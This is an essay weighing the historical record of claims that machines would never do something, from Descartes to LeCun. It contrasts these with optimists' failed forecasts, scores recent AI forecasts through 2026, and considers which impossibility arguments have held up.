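### Rules nobody could write and facts nobody wrote down

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a task that would be hard for computers. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behavior. The book claimed that driving would be hard to automate by one method, finding the rules and programming them, but it is often cited as having said that computers would never drive.

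The claim seemed reasonable in 2004, when the best entry in a desert race for driverless vehicles covered about 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. At intersections, where drivers make left turns, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles that caused injuries.

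Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules for driving a car. Waymo's engineers rely heavily on neural networks that learn from examples, and added detailed maps and sensors that measure distance directly. The company's cars still work only in areas it has prepared, so people can drive in many places the cars can't.

Yann LeCun made a more absolute claim on a podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, because everyone knows it, so a model trained on text would lack the information to learn it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. His claim applied only to models trained on text.

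GPT-4 answered such questions correctly when OpenAI released it 14 months later. It can't have just memorized LeCun's example, because nearly all of its training data was from before October 2021. GPT-4 was also trained on some images, but models trained only on text can answer the question too. LeCun may be right that few writers state the rule, but many describe its results, such as coffee spilling when someone bumps a table. A model that has to predict the next word in such descriptions benefits from learning how objects move together.

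In this case, the method that succeeded was the one LeCun had said would fail, unlike in translation, Go and driving. His broader view, that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on this example and is still unsettled.

### Claims that still stand

René Descartes made one of the oldest claims that machines would never do something in 1637. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he wrote that machines might do many things as well as people or better but "would infallibly fail in certain others". He argued that reason works in every kind of situation, but a machine needs a separate part for each action, and no machine could have enough parts for every situation in life.

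A single network can now translate, write software and prove theorems, so his reason has failed, but his conclusion is still true of every existing machine. The best systems of 2026 are far better than most people at mathematics, yet they can't do most of what a nurse or a plumber does in a day, and whether later machines will is an open question.

New methods won't overturn Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem, because it covers every possible program. Lucas and Penrose wanted the same certainty for their claims about human mathematicians, but their arguments depend on an assumption about consistency that nobody can establish.

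| Claim | Scope | Reason, and kind of impossibility | Outcome by December 2026 | Did the criticized method succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, 1637: machines will fail at some things people can do | any machine | too many parts needed; physical | reason failed, conclusion true so far | no |
| Lovelace, 1843: can't originate anything | the Analytical Engine | it follows orders; conceptual | never tested; false of computers in general | not applicable |
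| Jefferson, 1949: can't feel | any mechanism | signals aren't feelings; conceptual | undecided | not applicable |
| Turing's list, 1950 | any machine | induction from past machines; none of the four | mostly overturned, except for feelings | no, learning did |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic, high-quality translation | any program, but learning machines left aside | infinitely many facts; closest to mathematical | largely overturned for ordinary prose | no, learning did |
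| Dreyfus, 1965: little progress in chess, none in language | digital computers | can't zero in or tolerate ambiguity; closest to mathematical | overturned | yes in chess, no in language |
| Lighthill, 1973: no general-purpose robot | about 25 years | combinatorial explosion; closest to economic | held, and no such robot yet | no |
| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years | deadline | too many positions; closest to economic | overturned in 19 years | no, learning did |
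| Levy and Murnane, 2004: left turns in traffic | hand-written rules | nobody knows the rules; none of the four | overturned in some cities | no, learning did |
| LeCun, 2022: objects on a pushed table | models trained on text | information missing from text; none of the four | overturned in 14 months | yes |

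## How much should that record count against new claims?

Machines have mostly or entirely overturned six of the ten famous claims from Descartes's to LeCun's. Lighthill's forecast about robots held until its deadline, and the other three are undecided or untested. Six of the seven settled claims, or 86%, therefore failed.

That figure is a poor guide to how often claims that a machine will never do something turn out to be wrong. Such claims have no deadline, so unless someone proves one, it can fail on any day, but waiting can't confirm it. People also remember the failures better because they make better stories. Anyone who said in 1960 that no machine would ever work as a plumber has been right for more than 60 years, but few people would retell that prediction.

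### Counting the claims that are still open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2016 skeptics named 100 things they said no machine would do within 20 years. By 2026 machines have done 20 of them and still have ten years to do the other 80.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled claims only | 20 out of 20 | 100% |
| All claims, treating open ones as correct | 20 out of 100 | 20% |
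| All claims, allowing for the ten years left | (20 + 16) out of 100 | 36% |

Counting only settled claims makes the skeptics look wrong every time, because none of their claims can succeed before 2036. Counting the open claims as correct is too generous to the skeptics. The last row assumes that machines will do the remaining things at the same rate as before. They did 20% of the list in the first decade, and 20% of the remaining 80 is 16.

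But the rate might not stay the same. Perhaps only 40 of the 100 things are possible for machines, and they do half of the remaining possible ones each decade. They would then do 20 in the first decade and 10 in the second, and never more than 40 in total. If they instead did 20% of all those remaining each decade, they would have done 89 of the 100 after a century. In both cases, machines do 20 in the first decade. A series of failed claims that machines would never do something therefore shows that machines have been advancing, but not whether the things they still can't do are difficult or impossible.

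### The optimists' failures

Optimists who give no date have the opposite advantage, because "machines will do this eventually" can be proved right but not wrong. Early AI researchers did give dates. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to 1994, give or take ten years.

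Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of these forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found that people often exaggerate them. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within 20 years "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. The most extreme forecast, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

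Experts as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so the largest group was right.

The published forecasts are also a biased sample. Muehlhauser notes that most early papers on AI gave no opinion on how fast the field would progress, and that skeptics may have had less reason to write down a forecast. In one collection of 65 forecasts, about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews.

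Counting only settled claims can be as unfair to optimists as to skeptics. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 prominent forecasts. Five had been settled and one had come true, so the site reported a success rate of 20%. The correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the failures included a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The seven open forecasts may do better, because forecasts with early deadlines tend to be settled first and early deadlines are the hardest to meet.

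### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined predictions from both sides. They began with a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and the failed predictions followed the same pattern. They concluded that such dates contain little useful information.

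They then examined five famous works closely. They looked for predictions that events could prove wrong, even in works of pure philosophy, and tried to judge each one by what people knew when it appeared, because hindsight makes the outcome seem obvious.

Leading experts wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. They asked for ten men and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form concepts. They had also divided the problem sensibly into parts. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong. But they fault Dreyfus for pushing a good analysis of the difficulties too far and concluding that digital computers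 were near their limit.

Muehlhauser also admires Dreyfus's paper. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Dreyfus's claims look much better on that reading, but the reading is hard to reconcile with his statement that progress would need computers of an entirely different sort.

Searle's Chinese room sets no limit on what machines can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that programs made only of hand-written symbols and rules would not succeed, and they judged it correct. Another was that a project using brain-like components would have a better chance than one using ordinary programming. They thought it was too early to judge that prediction, and it is still hard to judge because today's best systems are networks loosely inspired by neurons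 but run on ordinary chips.

Armstrong and colleagues split Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were specific. But assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct, so a forecaster's own count is not a reliable measure of accuracy.

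The fifth work was Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted it as a warning about what could happen but not as proof that it would. They found overconfidence in all five cases. Predictions based on an explicit model did better than those based on an expert's intuition, which is a reason to trust skeptics who show their calculations over those who only state a conviction.

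They also distinguished goals that need steady work from those that need new insight, which are much harder to predict. Their example of a goal that needs insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, which Alpöge and Claude did in November 2026.

### Forecasts of the past two years

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

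| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
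| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | 2026 |

The researchers answered in December 2024, so their median estimate was off by 28 years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

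Todd's scoring favors the optimists, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low by April but can't be proved too high until December. Todd expected leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and says this may be too high. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment.

A fairer test uses forecasts whose deadlines have all passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters did underestimate progress, but by less than Todd's examples suggest.

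The most aggressive forecasts were too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) assessed its authors' own scenario, in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For an earlier period, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared experts' forecasts of 32 milestones with what had happened six years later, and judged them "just right" overall. The direction of the error has changed between periods, so correcting every new forecast by the same amount would be a mistake.

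### Impossibility claims that have lasted

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: doubling a cube, trisecting an angle, and constructing a square with the same area as a circle. Nobody had yet proved any of these impossible, but all four judgments have held for 250 years. In the following century, mathematicians proved that the three geometry problems couldn't be solved, and physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out machines that produce energy from nothing.

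In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrongly predicted that the first successful flying machine "will carry nothing heavier than an insect" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009). He explained why in an October 1903 article, which a newspaper summarized in *The Prospects for Flying*. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has four times the wing area, so each square meter of wing must carry twice the load.

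The arithmetic is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so flying about 40% faster makes up the difference. Engineers can also change the design. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared, and by 1905 they had covered 24 miles in one flight.

Newcomb had qualified his claim. Today in Science History quotes him as ruling out flight only with "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and as thinking that the twentieth century might well discover natural forces that would let people fly. But the Wrights used wood, cloth and a gasoline engine, so even his qualified claim was wrong. Birds, which are much heavier than insects, had also already shown that the laws of nature allow heavier-than-air flight.

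The claims that lasted cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. They follow from a theorem or from a law with strong independent support, and it is clear exactly what would count as a counterexample. Turing's result about the halting problem has the same features. Newcomb treated his argument as if it applied to every way of enlarging a machine, when it covered only one.

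Even a durable claim may exclude less than it seems to. It is impossible to trisect every angle with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but anyone who puts two marks on the ruler can do it. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about the No Free Lunch theorems, which don't rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

The record of failed claims that something could never be done is no evidence against a valid proof, which has to be judged on its steps and assumptions. It is strong evidence against inferring "never" from "nobody knows how", because that inference has failed so often. Claims that one particular method will fail deserve an intermediate amount of trust. They have often been right about the method, but they give little reason to expect that no other method will work.

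### Changing the test

Believers in AI complain that skeptics name a test, watch a machine pass it, and then say the test never required intelligence. *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) quotes an old saying that what computers can already do is "machine learning" and what they can't yet do is "artificial intelligence", a definition under which no machine's success can prove a skeptic wrong.

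Skeptics reply that the tests were poor measures, and they have a good case about chess. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue then beat the world champion at chess but could do nothing else. The researchers had been wrong about what chess requires, and it would have been foolish to keep using it as a test of general intelligence.

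But a skeptic who replies that chess, then translation, then original mathematics turned out not to need general intelligence is admitting to a poor record at picking tasks that do. That record should lower our confidence in the next task the skeptic picks, and it should make optimists more careful about treating success on one test as a sign of general ability.

Standards can also shift in the other direction. Karpf says that since about 2022 people have used "AI" for every kind of machine learning, from spam filters to systems that don't exist yet. This lets companies take credit for old, dependable technology when they promote speculative systems.

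Both sides could avoid much of this dispute by writing down beforehand what would change their minds.

### A never claim with a date

One skeptic came close to doing so in an online forum post in October 2025. They put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and defined AGI to include learning from as few examples as people need. Their evidence included failed forecasts by optimists, such as that AI would soon replace radiologists.

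Because the claim has a date and a probability, we can compare it with a rival forecast. Suppose the rival gives AGI a 10% chance by the same date, and take the skeptic's figure as exactly 0.1%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favors the rival by a factor of 100. If it doesn't, the result favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.11, because the skeptic gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the rival gave it 90%. The skeptic would need about 22 independent successes like this to be favored by ten to one, while a single failure would count heavily against the skeptic.

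The definition could still cause a dispute in 2032. A reader objected that machines could automate all human labor while learning less efficiently than people. If that happened, the skeptic could say AGI had not arrived, and most other people would probably disagree. Naming a judge or a specific test in advance would prevent this.

Another reader replied that an accurate description of 2025's language models would have sounded just as unlikely in 2018. The skeptic answered that a lot of progress in seven years doesn't show that the next seven will bring enough. This is fair, but it supports uncertainty better than it supports a figure below 0.1%.

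Smaller predictions with earlier dates would give evidence sooner. In the comments below the post, the skeptic said it would count as a novel idea if a language model could read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs when asked. Little more than a year later, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The forecast about 2032 may still come true, but the post had relied heavily on the claim that language models can't solve truly new problems.
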